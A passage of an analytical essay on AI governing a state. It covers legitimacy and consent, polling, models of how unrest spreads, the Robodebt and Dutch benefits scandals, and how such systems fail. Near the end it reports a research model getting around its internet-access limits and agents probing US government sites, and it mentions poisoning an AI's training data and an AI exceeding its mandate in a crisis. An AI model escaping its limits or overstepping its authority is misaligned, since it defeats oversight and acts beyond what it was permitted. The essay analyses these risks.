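Rost finds that the design fails on legitimacy, arbitrary power, the limits of its mandate and the ability to survive failure, and that these failures would persist in any version of it. Better institutions might keep the mandate limited, and several AIs checking one another might make the system less fragile. But he thinks legitimacy and freedom from arbitrary power would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that people can understand and challenge whoever rules them.

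People may be unable to follow an AI's reasoning because a company keeps its model secret or because engineers lack the tools to interpret it. Rost regards these as problems that law or research could solve. It would be worse if people could see every step of the reasoning and still not understand it, since they could never judge whether the reasons were acceptable. Rost expects this from a superintelligence, because an AI limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage.

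That last step is doubtful, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer might search billions of railway timetables in a way nobody could follow, but a clerk can check that no two trains in the chosen timetable need the same platform at once. An AI government could likewise find a budget by methods nobody could understand and then give reasons for it that economists could test. It is unclear how much of government works like this, and a forecast of a new tax's effects over twenty years would be much harder to check than a timetable.

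An AI can govern a state without being superintelligent. In the imaginary republic, a competent economist could have understood the fuel formula, but the ministries had stopped hiring economists. The premise about reasons is most convincing for states that no longer employ people who could check the AI's work.

### Contesting decisions and removing the ruler

Lazar holds that people, or their representatives, must be able to challenge what those in power decide and ultimately replace them. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that people are unfree whenever someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. An AI that could stop anyone's pension at will would therefore dominate pensioners even if it paid them all on time for fifty years.

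Defenders of AI rule could say that machines would handle complaints better than people do. A tribunal may take eight months to hear an appeal, whereas an AI could hear it in a minute, in any language, and admit a mistake without embarrassment. Judges and central bankers are also hard to remove, and few people think this makes them tyrants. These are good points, and an AI appeal might be best for simple errors such as a wrong date of birth. But northerners who think the formula itself is unjust need to be heard by someone other than the system that produced it.

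Rost explains why judges and central bankers are a poor comparison for a governing AI. A central bank publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators and can have its leaders replaced. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face questions from legislators or get a new governor. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge how well the AI is doing. The checks could also weaken, though less severely, with a less capable AI in any state that has lost its own experts.

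Legal limits may not hold either. In emergencies, the Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Romans could hold dictators to the limit because a dictator lived among them and needed them to obey. Rost also expects an AI's mandate to widen as it succeeds, and says an AI may exceed its authority in a crisis and get legislators' approval afterwards. An elected majority could support each of these steps, and the legislature could still end up with very little to decide.

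### Could a referendum authorise AI rule?

People also need to know who rules them and by whose permission. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and in secret, and keeps no record of the choice. The constables cannot prove that anyone appointed them, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give them authority has failed. An AI government could have a similar problem. A supplier's engineers trained the model, a ministry gave it a goal and the model wrote the fuel formula, so northerners may be unable to trace the cut to anyone they authorised.

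A single referendum may not give an AI government lasting consent. Suppose that 80% of a country's voters choose an AI government in a free and well-informed vote, and it performs well for thirty years, with rising incomes, honest administration and no wars. Suppose also that by then nobody can dismiss the AI and no other country will admit the people it governs. Everyone under 48 was too young to vote in the referendum. If they make up 60% of the population, and the older people voted like the country as a whole, only 32% of the current population voted for the AI.

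The vote surely counted for something at the start, since very few governments win 80% in a free election. No living American voted for the US constitution either, and most people don't think this makes it illegitimate. But Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that no generation had the right to bind the next, and he calculated that laws and constitutions should expire after nineteen years.

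But Americans alive today can amend their constitution and vote out the people who govern under it, while the citizens in the thought experiment can do neither. When the original voters chose their government, they took away their children's power to choose one. Lazar compares authorising a government to consent, which makes an act permissible only until the person withdraws it. If citizens can't withdraw their authorisation, the old vote can't show that they still agree.

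The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor man with no means of leaving his country does not freely consent to its government by staying. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. The same argument applies to citizens whom no other country will admit.

If citizens could dismiss the AI at a vote every five years and kept choosing it, most of the objection would disappear, even though the first voters were dying off. Letting them leave but not dismiss it would be less satisfactory, because people with old parents or little money would be unable to go. The power to dismiss the AI seems to matter most, but it would mean little if nobody could pay the pensions the month after the vote.

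The AI might offer to measure consent continuously by analysing what people write and do, which would remove the need to organise votes but make the AI the judge of its own popularity. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that voters decide for themselves how to express their preference and each vote counts once, whereas an AI that infers preferences weights them in ways that people can hardly interpret.

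A referendum can therefore authorise AI rule for as long as people can hold another one and act on the result. This condition is hard to reconcile with an AI-governed state as defined earlier, unless the country could restore human government in five years but not in five weeks.

The citizens in the thought experiment would not necessarily revolt. After thirty good years most of them would probably be content, and the government could be stable without having the right to rule. The danger is that their contentment might depend only on the government's results. Without elections, neither they nor the AI would have a reliable way to find out if that contentment had faded.

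### What people tell pollsters

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers the company's poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and called the results dangerous. The questions, printed in full in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), were worded in a way that would tend to raise support for giving AI power. The question on public policy included a reminder that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, and the one on armies referred to the war in Ukraine. Both asked people to imagine that AI continues to improve.

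Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a survey of adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) gives the sample size as 5,023. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reported the survey's result on government.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public involvement in AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It recruited them online, and 67% were under 35. It says the sample does not represent any country's population.

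| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should an advanced AI control most public policy decisions, in place of most human lawmakers? | Rasmussen Reports, US likely voters under 40 | 41% support, 49% oppose, 10% not sure |
| Should an advanced AI determine people's rights, under a revised constitution? | Rasmussen Reports, same people | 36% support, 56% oppose |
| Should an advanced AI control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war? | Rasmussen Reports, same people | 35% support, 56% oppose |
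| Should AI play a role in decisions about how to govern the country? | Pew Research Center, US adults | 60% oppose |
| Could AI make better decisions for you than elected representatives? | Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | 36.6% agree |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it ever decide the rules everyone lives under? | Collective Intelligence Project, same round | 65.8% say never |
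| How would you most like community decisions handled? | Collective Intelligence Project, same round | 49.7% want AI to explain the issues while they decide; 8.4% want a human to decide for them; 3.7% want an AI to |

More than a third of people in the Global Dialogues thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but fewer than 4% wanted it to make their community's decisions for them. The questions concern different kinds of decision, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, the gap and the 65.8% who would refuse even a more accurate AI are together the best evidence here that good results alone would not satisfy most people. Few wanted a human to decide for them either, which suggests that they objected more to losing their say than to AI making the decisions.

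The belief that AI would decide better seems fairly stable. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% held it in earlier survey rounds, almost the same share as in the ninth. Much of its appeal may come from people's low regard for politicians. In a 2025 round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that this round covered 1,052 people in 68 countries.

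Such approval might not last through a crisis. People who told Rasmussen's pollsters they would support AI rule were imagining an AI that had kept improving, but in a crisis they would be judging the one that had just cut their fuel. After ten years of AI rule, they would also stop comparing the AI with the politicians they disliked in 2025 and would blame it for whatever was wrong.

People also learn how the system works during a crisis. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* found that telling people about useful, routine uses of AI raised their trust in government but made them feel less in control. People who read about the difficulties of delegating to AI trusted government less than those who read about human administration. The participants only read about these problems, so the experiment can't show how people would react to living with them, but it does suggest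 that early approval depends partly on not having thought about the drawbacks.

People might also discover which company supplied the AI that governed them. Those who liked the AI may still distrust a company that controls the national payroll. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 15.5% of people distrusted AI chatbots and 36.9% distrusted AI companies.

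On the other hand, human governments often become more popular at the start of a war or disaster, and an AI that handled a flood well might gain support in the same way. Familiarity could also win over some people who object to AI rule today. Even so, average approval would be a poor guide to the risk of revolt. About a third of the young voters in Rasmussen's poll strongly opposed AI control of public policy, and a much smaller group could cause serious unrest, especially if concentrated in one region.

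### Abiri's remedies and their limits

Abiri proposes three principles that would make people more likely to accept AI rule. The first is integration, which means that institutions whose authority people already accept, such as a legislature, set the AI's rules, publish their reasons and revise the rules on a known timetable. The second is familiarity, which means that ordinary people can find the rules in plain language and in a form their country is used to, and can predict how the rules will affect them. The third is contestation, which means that people can get a prompt and impartial review by someone with access to the system's records and the power to correct a decision. Successful appeals should lead to changes in the rules.

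These measures could have helped the imaginary republic. Parliament would have debated the fuel formula before adopting it, and northerners would have known about the cut in time to object. A tribunal outside the system could have heard their appeals. Some dockers would still have been angry, but they would have had something to try before striking.

Abiri accepts that law can't order people to believe in a government. He also warns that organisations sometimes adopt procedures for show, and that people lose trust when appeals never change anything. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, illustrates another limit. Procedures like the board's can improve how a company makes decisions, but they can't justify its having so much power over speech.

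Abiri designed all three remedies for AI that operates under a functioning legislature and courts, so they work best while human institutions are still strong. A parliament that only signs what an AI drafts could hold the debate and publish the reasons but still be unable to write a different formula. A right of appeal lets people overturn individual decisions but not dismiss the government.

The remedies also can't settle every conflict of interest. Northerners who had read the rules, spoken at the hearing and received a polite explanation would still have a third less fuel in January. Tyler studied people dealing with the police and courts in a city that had working heating, so his findings may not apply to people facing a fuel shortage.

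## How lost consent could turn into mass unrest

Unpopular governments often last for decades and then fall within weeks. East Germany's communists ruled for forty years and lost power in the autumn of 1989, about three months after small crowds began gathering in Leipzig on Monday evenings. Many East Germans had disliked their government for most of that time, so dislike alone can't explain why they revolted when they did. An AI government that had lost its people's consent might likewise face almost no open opposition for years and then widespread opposition within a month.

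### Why discontent can stay quiet

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) noted that joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. His model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. This change raises the average threshold only from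 49.5 to 49.51, but it shrinks the riot from 100 people to one.

The same process works for any spread of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of people rioting in round t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). For example, if 60% of a crowd is rioting in one round, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less riots in the next. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

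Real people don't stick to exact thresholds, so a single missing person matters less than Granovetter's example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who sometimes act a little too early or too late. By their formula, someone who needs to see two rioters but sees only one has about a 45% chance of joining anyway. They simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, everyone eventually rioted in every crowd, and crowds of 1,000 reached that point faster than crowds of 100.

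In a republic of nine million, one cautious docker probably wouldn't save an AI government from a population ready to revolt. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness could start riots in crowds that had much less interest in rioting and where nobody was willing to go first, and that these riots were hard to predict. These results come from simulations in which everyone can see the whole crowd. In a real country, people mostly see their neighbours and what is on their phones, so people in one port may not know about a strike in the next.

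### Why a government that watches everyone may still be surprised

People also hide what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In his model, people ignore their own effect on who governs because it is tiny. They decide which side to take in public by weighing the rewards and punishments against the discomfort of lying about what they think.

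Suppose x measures how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people she expects to support it openly. She openly supports the opposition when F(S) + N(x) is greater than f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). F is her reward for publicly siding with the opposition and f is her reward for siding with the government, and each grows with the size of that side. N is the comfort of staying close to her real opinion. When S rises a little, some people with a lower x also start to support the opposition openly, which raises S again. A small event that raises S can therefore bring down a government that looked secure.

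Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

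Once people start to protest, they also learn from one another how many oppose the government. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes how the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied a model of this learning to the protests in Leipzig. In the model, a regime collapses once protests have revealed enough opposition to it. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, so anyone who had thought they were alone in disliking the government could see that many others disliked it too.

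An AI government could repeat the shah's mistake even if it read people's messages and followed their payments, because people who know that a system reads their messages write different ones. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the same point about censorship in China, where people get round the filters with puns and words that sound like banned ones.

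Potential rebels are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) considers a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a real threat. In the imaginary republic, that would mean 900 people. The system would flag 891 of them, along with about 90,000 people who are not threats. If the police questioned everyone on the list, they would give those 90,000 a new reason to dislike the government.

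Even a machine that could read minds would struggle to predict unrest, because a person's threshold for joining in concerns a situation that hasn't happened yet. A dockworker may not know what she would do if 50,000 people marched past her window. A perfect opinion poll would also have found almost no difference between Granovetter's two crowds.

Surveillance does help rulers in other ways. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times and found that it led to more arrests of political activists. In Granovetter's terms, the police were removing people with low thresholds, which his example shows can have a large effect. Xu also found that local governments then spent less on public goods. They seem to have used surveillance in place of concessions, which would leave the original complaints unresolved.

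Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, work out when hidden opinions are most dangerous to a ruler. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular, and then a crowd cheers him. If people who disliked him would cheer only 10% of the time, the cheering should raise his estimate to 87%. If fear would make them cheer 75% of the time, it should rise only to 47%. A very repressive ruler therefore ignores the cheering and calls out his security forces anyway, which costs him little because he already pays them. The danger is greatest in moderately repressive states, where calling out the forces is expensive and the ruler takes the risk of believing the cheers. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu took that risk in December 1989, but a crowd that his own officials had assembled began to jeer, and he was dead within four days.

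An AI government might be in the same position as Ceaușescu if it relied on measures of contentment that people had learned to fake. A secret ballot would be a much better measure, since people can vote against the government without their neighbours or employers knowing.

### Mistakes that hit everyone at once

One wrong formula can cut thousands of people's benefits at once, so AI rule could give many people the same grievance at the same moment, which is what an opposition needs. The two best-known failures of automated administration show how much damage such errors can do, but also that the victims may not revolt.

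Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Its software took each person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost his job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when he truthfully reported nothing. The government asked him to explain the difference, and if he couldn't, it decided that he owed money. Officials had previously sent about 20,000 of these notices a year, but by early 2017 the software was sending about that many each week.

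The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment that approved the final settlement, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money out of their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

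The government kept using the averaging method until a court challenge in 2019, even though tribunals had repeatedly rejected it and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" (quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). RNZ (2025) reported that the inquiry also found the scheme had caused several suicides. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. RNZ puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

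Few individuals faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people the commission investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister (SBS, *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*). It also ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges.

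The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted longer and ruined more of its victims, though software played a smaller part in it. Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parent who made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk and helped choose which ones officials checked. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so foreigners were more likely to be checked.

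Officials then stopped the payments and demanded the money back, and the highest administrative court upheld their harsh reading of the law until October 2019. The scandal is therefore evidence about bad law and suspicious officials as much as about automation. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each of whom could claim at least €30,000. The authorities had taken more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, although nobody has established how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. His party came first in the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

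### Why neither scandal led to violence

Neither scandal led to riots, let alone fighting. An obvious explanation is that the victims had peaceful ways to get redress. An AI-governed state might not keep all of them.

| Check | Robodebt | Dutch scandal | In an AI-governed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Tribunals ruled against the method for years; a Federal Court case helped to end it | The highest administrative court backed the tax authority until 2019 | Could survive, but a ruling helps little if nobody can recalculate the payments |
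| Press and campaigners | Volunteers published victims' stories on a website, #NotMyDebt, from early 2017 | Reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the scandal, with help from members of parliament | Could survive, but with fewer officials to leak documents |
| Inquiries | A Royal Commission questioned ministers and officials | A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in 2020 | Could survive, and might have better records to work with |
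| Elections | The Labor Party promised the Royal Commission and won in 2022 | Voters could have removed Rutte in 2021 but did not | Might continue, but the winners couldn't quickly change what the AI does |

These checks worked slowly. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and some Dutch parents waited more than a decade. Many of the victims stayed peaceful without any hope of winning in the end, though that hope may have kept others peaceful.

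The victims' situation may explain more. Robodebt affected less than 2% of Australians, who lived all over the country and were mostly poor. Each was notified separately by letter, and many assumed that the mistake was their own or were ashamed to mention it. They couldn't see how many others there were, which makes revolt unlikely on both Granovetter's and Kuran's accounts. The #NotMyDebt campaign made their numbers visible, but by then journalists and lawyers were ready to take up the stories. A fuel cut in the northern provinces would be different because everyone in the region would know about it on the same day and nobody would be ashamed to talk about it.

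China in 2022 is a closer comparison, because its people had no competitive elections or independent courts. During the covid pandemic, a green, yellow or red "health code" on people's phones determined where they could go. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that officials in Henan province apparently turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against the covid controls broke out in several cities, and some people held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December.

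Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the protests as a failure of automated control. This is only partly convincing, because people were angry mainly about lockdowns ordered by human leaders, and a deadly fire in the city of Ürümqi set off the November protests. Still, the case suggests that unrest over automated controls can start quickly where people have few other ways to object. The protests ended without a civil war because the government was able to change its policy within days.

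That last step might be the hardest for an AI-governed state. Australia could stop Robodebt because its welfare agency still had staff to check cases by hand, and pensions went out as usual in the meantime. If the imaginary republic's courts had struck down the fuel formula, somebody would still have had to write a new one before winter.

The loss of officials would also weaken the press and inquiries. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored it, but it came to light three years later and became important evidence. A ministry without lawyers would have nobody to write such a memo. But people can lie about what they did, while software can keep a complete record of its actions. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* notes the Royal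 Commission's finding that public servants had tried to mislead the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. An AI government that published its records could be easier to investigate than Australia's was.

### Nobody to dismiss

Rutte's resignation changed little in practice, but it let angry voters blame him rather than the Dutch constitution. People under AI rule, like those in the dictatorships Huntington described, might have only the whole system to blame.

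An AI government could try to imitate a resignation by retiring the model that made the mistake and buying another from a different supplier. This might work once, especially if the fault was technical. It would be less likely to satisfy northerners who believed the old model had done exactly what the government wanted, because its replacement would have the same instructions.

There is also some evidence that people get less angry with machines than with other people. In experiments that Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published in 2022, people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated against job applicants than when a person did, partly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. This could make AI rule calmer than human rule. But the participants were judging someone else's treatment, and they might feel differently about a machine that had stopped their own wages.

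People who can't remove a ruler may attack whatever they can reach. In the spring of 2020, a very small number of arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts, many apparently because they falsely believed that 5G networks had something to do with covid. In a country that depended on three data centres, a similar number of people with a real grievance could do far more harm by burning down the substations that powered those centres.

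### Displaced officials and professionals

A revolt also needs people who can organise it, and AI rule could create them by putting officials and professionals out of work. Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, sets out this argument in the Small Wars Journal article on AI and civil war, using the work of Turchin and Goldstone:

1. Living standards stagnate or fall for most people, who lose trust in the government.
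2. A society produces many more people who expect elite positions than it has positions to give them. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction".
3. Some of the disappointed become "counter-elites", who use popular anger to lead a revolt. They are more dangerous than other rebels because they have money and know people in the army, business and government.
4. The state tries to suppress them, which can set off a revolution or a civil war.

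Heath adds that advanced AI would make the second step much worse. Earlier automation mostly took jobs from people without degrees. AI could replace lawyers, analysts and programmers, who have more means to fight back. He thinks democracies would be especially vulnerable because they are less willing than dictatorships to purge or imprison ambitious rivals.

One remedy he discusses is to give surplus graduates state jobs, as China does to some extent. An AI-governed state would have abolished many of those jobs, removing a traditional way of keeping educated people content just as companies were hiring fewer of them.

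The 75% rate of political collapse that Heath cites may come from *End Times* (2023), where Turchin says that about three-quarters of the crises in his team's historical database ended in revolution, civil war or both. If so, Heath misreads the figure, because the database covers only societies already in crisis and omits those that had too many would-be elites but stayed calm. Suppose 100 societies had elite overproduction and 40 of them fell into crisis. If 75% of those crises ended in revolution or civil war, that would be 30 of the 100 societies. Nobody knows how many societies actually stayed calm, so the 75% can't serve as a forecast for a country with too many would-be elites.

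Elite overproduction is also hard to measure. A researcher who already knows that a country had a revolution can usually find some group of ambitious people who could not get the positions they wanted. Turchin forecast in 2010 that instability in the United States and Europe would rise around 2020. He was broadly correct, but one forecast is limited support for a theory about all complex societies.

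Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, offer a rival account that leaves out education. They expect the main strain to come from ageing populations, because there will be fewer workers to pay for more pensions and health care. In China the working-age share of the population is on course to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. On their account, an AI government that made the economy productive enough to pay for pensions might prevent the kind of crisis that Heath expects AI to cause.

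Southern Europe is another problem for Heath. In 2013 youth unemployment was above 50% in Spain and Greece, and many of the unemployed had degrees. They protested in huge numbers. In Spain a new party, Podemos, entered the national parliament in 2015, and in Greece Syriza, a left-wing party that had been small before the debt crisis, won power the same year. Neither country came close to civil war. Ambitious people have less reason to raise a militia when they can win office by founding or joining a party, but an AI-governed state might have no office worth winning.

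The risk of unrest would also depend on how a government removed its officials. The imaginary republic stopped replacing people who retired, so those who left had pensions and little reason to rebel, though graduates who had trained for those jobs may have felt cheated. Mass dismissals would create a larger, angrier group who knew how the ministries worked. These people would also be best able to restart the payroll by hand. A government could pay some of them a retainer to keep their skills up, which would ease their grievance and give it more people to fall back on.

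### From low legitimacy to unrest

Low trust in government is common and seldom leads to revolt. According to the Small Wars Journal article, the share of Americans who trust their government has rarely risen above 20% since 2008. The United States has had very large protests since then, and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but its government has kept working. A poll showing that most people disliked their AI government would therefore be weak evidence that they were about to revolt.

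Sudden losses seem to predict unrest better. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), the economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, demonstrations, general strikes and assassinations became more frequent when governments cut spending. Tax rises had much less effect. On this evidence, the northerners' fuel cut is a more plausible trigger for unrest than a general feeling that machines shouldn't rule, although that feeling might determine how many people joined in.

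Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A recession can force a government to cut spending and also anger people for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. Ponticelli and Voth allowed for economic growth in their calculations, but they couldn't rule out every such cause. Unrest can also lower legitimacy, for instance when police kill protesters and turn people who had stayed at home against the government. A survey taken after the killings would then show low legitimacy at a time of large protests, and a reader could wrongly conclude that low legitimacy had caused the protests.

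Fear also distorts the figures. If Kuran is right, some of the most hated governments will do well in opinion polls, which would hide a real link between low legitimacy and revolt. Historians face the opposite problem, because once a government has fallen, many people wrongly remember having always opposed it.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show half of a sample a list of three politicians who are safe to discuss, and the other half the same list plus the president. They then ask only how many of the people on the list each person supports. The difference between the two averages estimates the president's support without anyone having to admit to opposing him. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in early 2015, about 80% of people seemed to support Vladimir Putin, nearly as many as said so when asked directly. Hidden opposition may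 therefore be smaller than Kuran's examples suggest, at least in some countries. But the method measures opinions, and most of those Russians had never had to decide whether to join a crowd.

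## How an AI-run government could stop working

An AI government could stop working even if most people were content with it. The damage would then depend on how fast engineers could restore the system and how much people could do by hand in the meantime.

### Faults and halts

A fault can stop a system or leave it running with wrong results. A stop is easier to notice, because people will complain the same day if their pensions do not arrive. An update that cuts some widows' pensions by 2% might go unnoticed for a year. By then other systems will have used the wrong figures to set tax and rent, and last month's backup will contain the same errors.

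Restoring a failed system may take longer than finding the fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of them couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair those machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days.

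The argument that Turchin and Denkenberger made in 2018 about a world-ruling AI that halts mostly applies to a single country too:

1. As an AI grows more complex, its possible internal states multiply until nobody can test them all.
2. Some faults therefore stay hidden, and one of them may stop the AI.
3. Everything the AI controls stops with it, except for machines that can act without central supervision, which may become dangerous.
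4. A more advanced AI controls more, so its halt does more harm.

The arithmetic behind the first step is sound. A system with only 100 on–off settings has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest several ways the halt could happen. A hardware error could corrupt a central computer, or an AI that rewrites its own code could add a new fault with each version. An AI could also lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. They also consider stranger causes, such as an AI giving up because it concludes that its goals are arbitrary.

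The second step is weaker. Nobody tests every state of an airliner's software either, yet it very rarely fails, because engineers keep the critical parts small and separate. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think a halt late in an AI's development is unlikely, and hope that an advanced AI would design a "safe mode" for itself. They add that a less centralised AI would withstand faults better, although its parts might fight one another.

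Whether everything stops depends on what designers program each machine to do when it loses contact. A water pump should keep to its last setting, traffic lights should flash amber, and an armed drone should land. Designers should not give them all the same instruction, because shutting everything down would cut off the water and keeping everything running would leave the drones in the air.

### Attacks

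An attack is harder to recover from than an accident because engineers can't trust their backups until they know when the intruder got in. Costa Rica faced this problem in April 2022, when a criminal group called Conti encrypted computers at the finance ministry and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay. The attacks reached almost 30 public bodies, and the ministry switched off its tax and customs platforms for about two months. On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. The fund shut down its digital patient records and had to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments.

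People kept the state running by improvising. Customs officers cleared goods with forms and emails, and doctors wrote their notes by hand. The treasury paid public employees by repeating an earlier payroll, which left thousands of teachers underpaid or unpaid, and some protested in the streets. Rodrigo Chaves, who became president on 8 May, declared a national emergency, which let agencies skip some of the usual procedures. Microsoft and several foreign governments helped with the repairs. By one common estimate the disruption cost about $30 million a day, but it did not lead to armed violence.

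Costa Rica's hospitals had switched to digital records less than a decade before the cyberattack, so many nurses and doctors had worked with paper records. If the attack had happened twenty years later, most staff would never have used them.

Attackers could also change what an AI does without stopping it, for example by slipping false cases into the data it learns from. This could be worse for a government than a ransomware attack, because officials might not know that anything was wrong.

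### When a supplier withdraws

A government's systems can stop without a technical fault or an attack if their supplier goes bankrupt, quarrels with the government over price, or obeys another country's sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake, after the European Union placed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

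Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that leading AI companies could gain the power to launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them critical applications. This is part of a worst case he considers unlikely, in which a few companies in the United States and China come to dominate the world economy. A government that depends on a single company could be vulnerable long before that.

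AI companies have also begun to stop their own models for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model got around the limits on its internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that this was the second halt in three months. The first was narrower and followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a two-week stop to one method of training for models that OpenAI meant to release, and a longer hold on some other work. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use, which means letting a model operate other software.

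The pause doesn't seem to have affected customers. OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference", its own running of the models, on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which suggests that the company had stopped only its own work and kept serving paying users. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly with data from two American public bodies, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The department said it had found no effect on its website or databases, and none of the press reports names a public body that lost a service because of the pause.

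The episode is good evidence that a supplier may stop its best models at short notice, but it shows very little about how a dependent government would cope. If the ban on tool use had applied to customers, a ministry's AI could still have drafted letters to pensioners but couldn't have paid their pensions.

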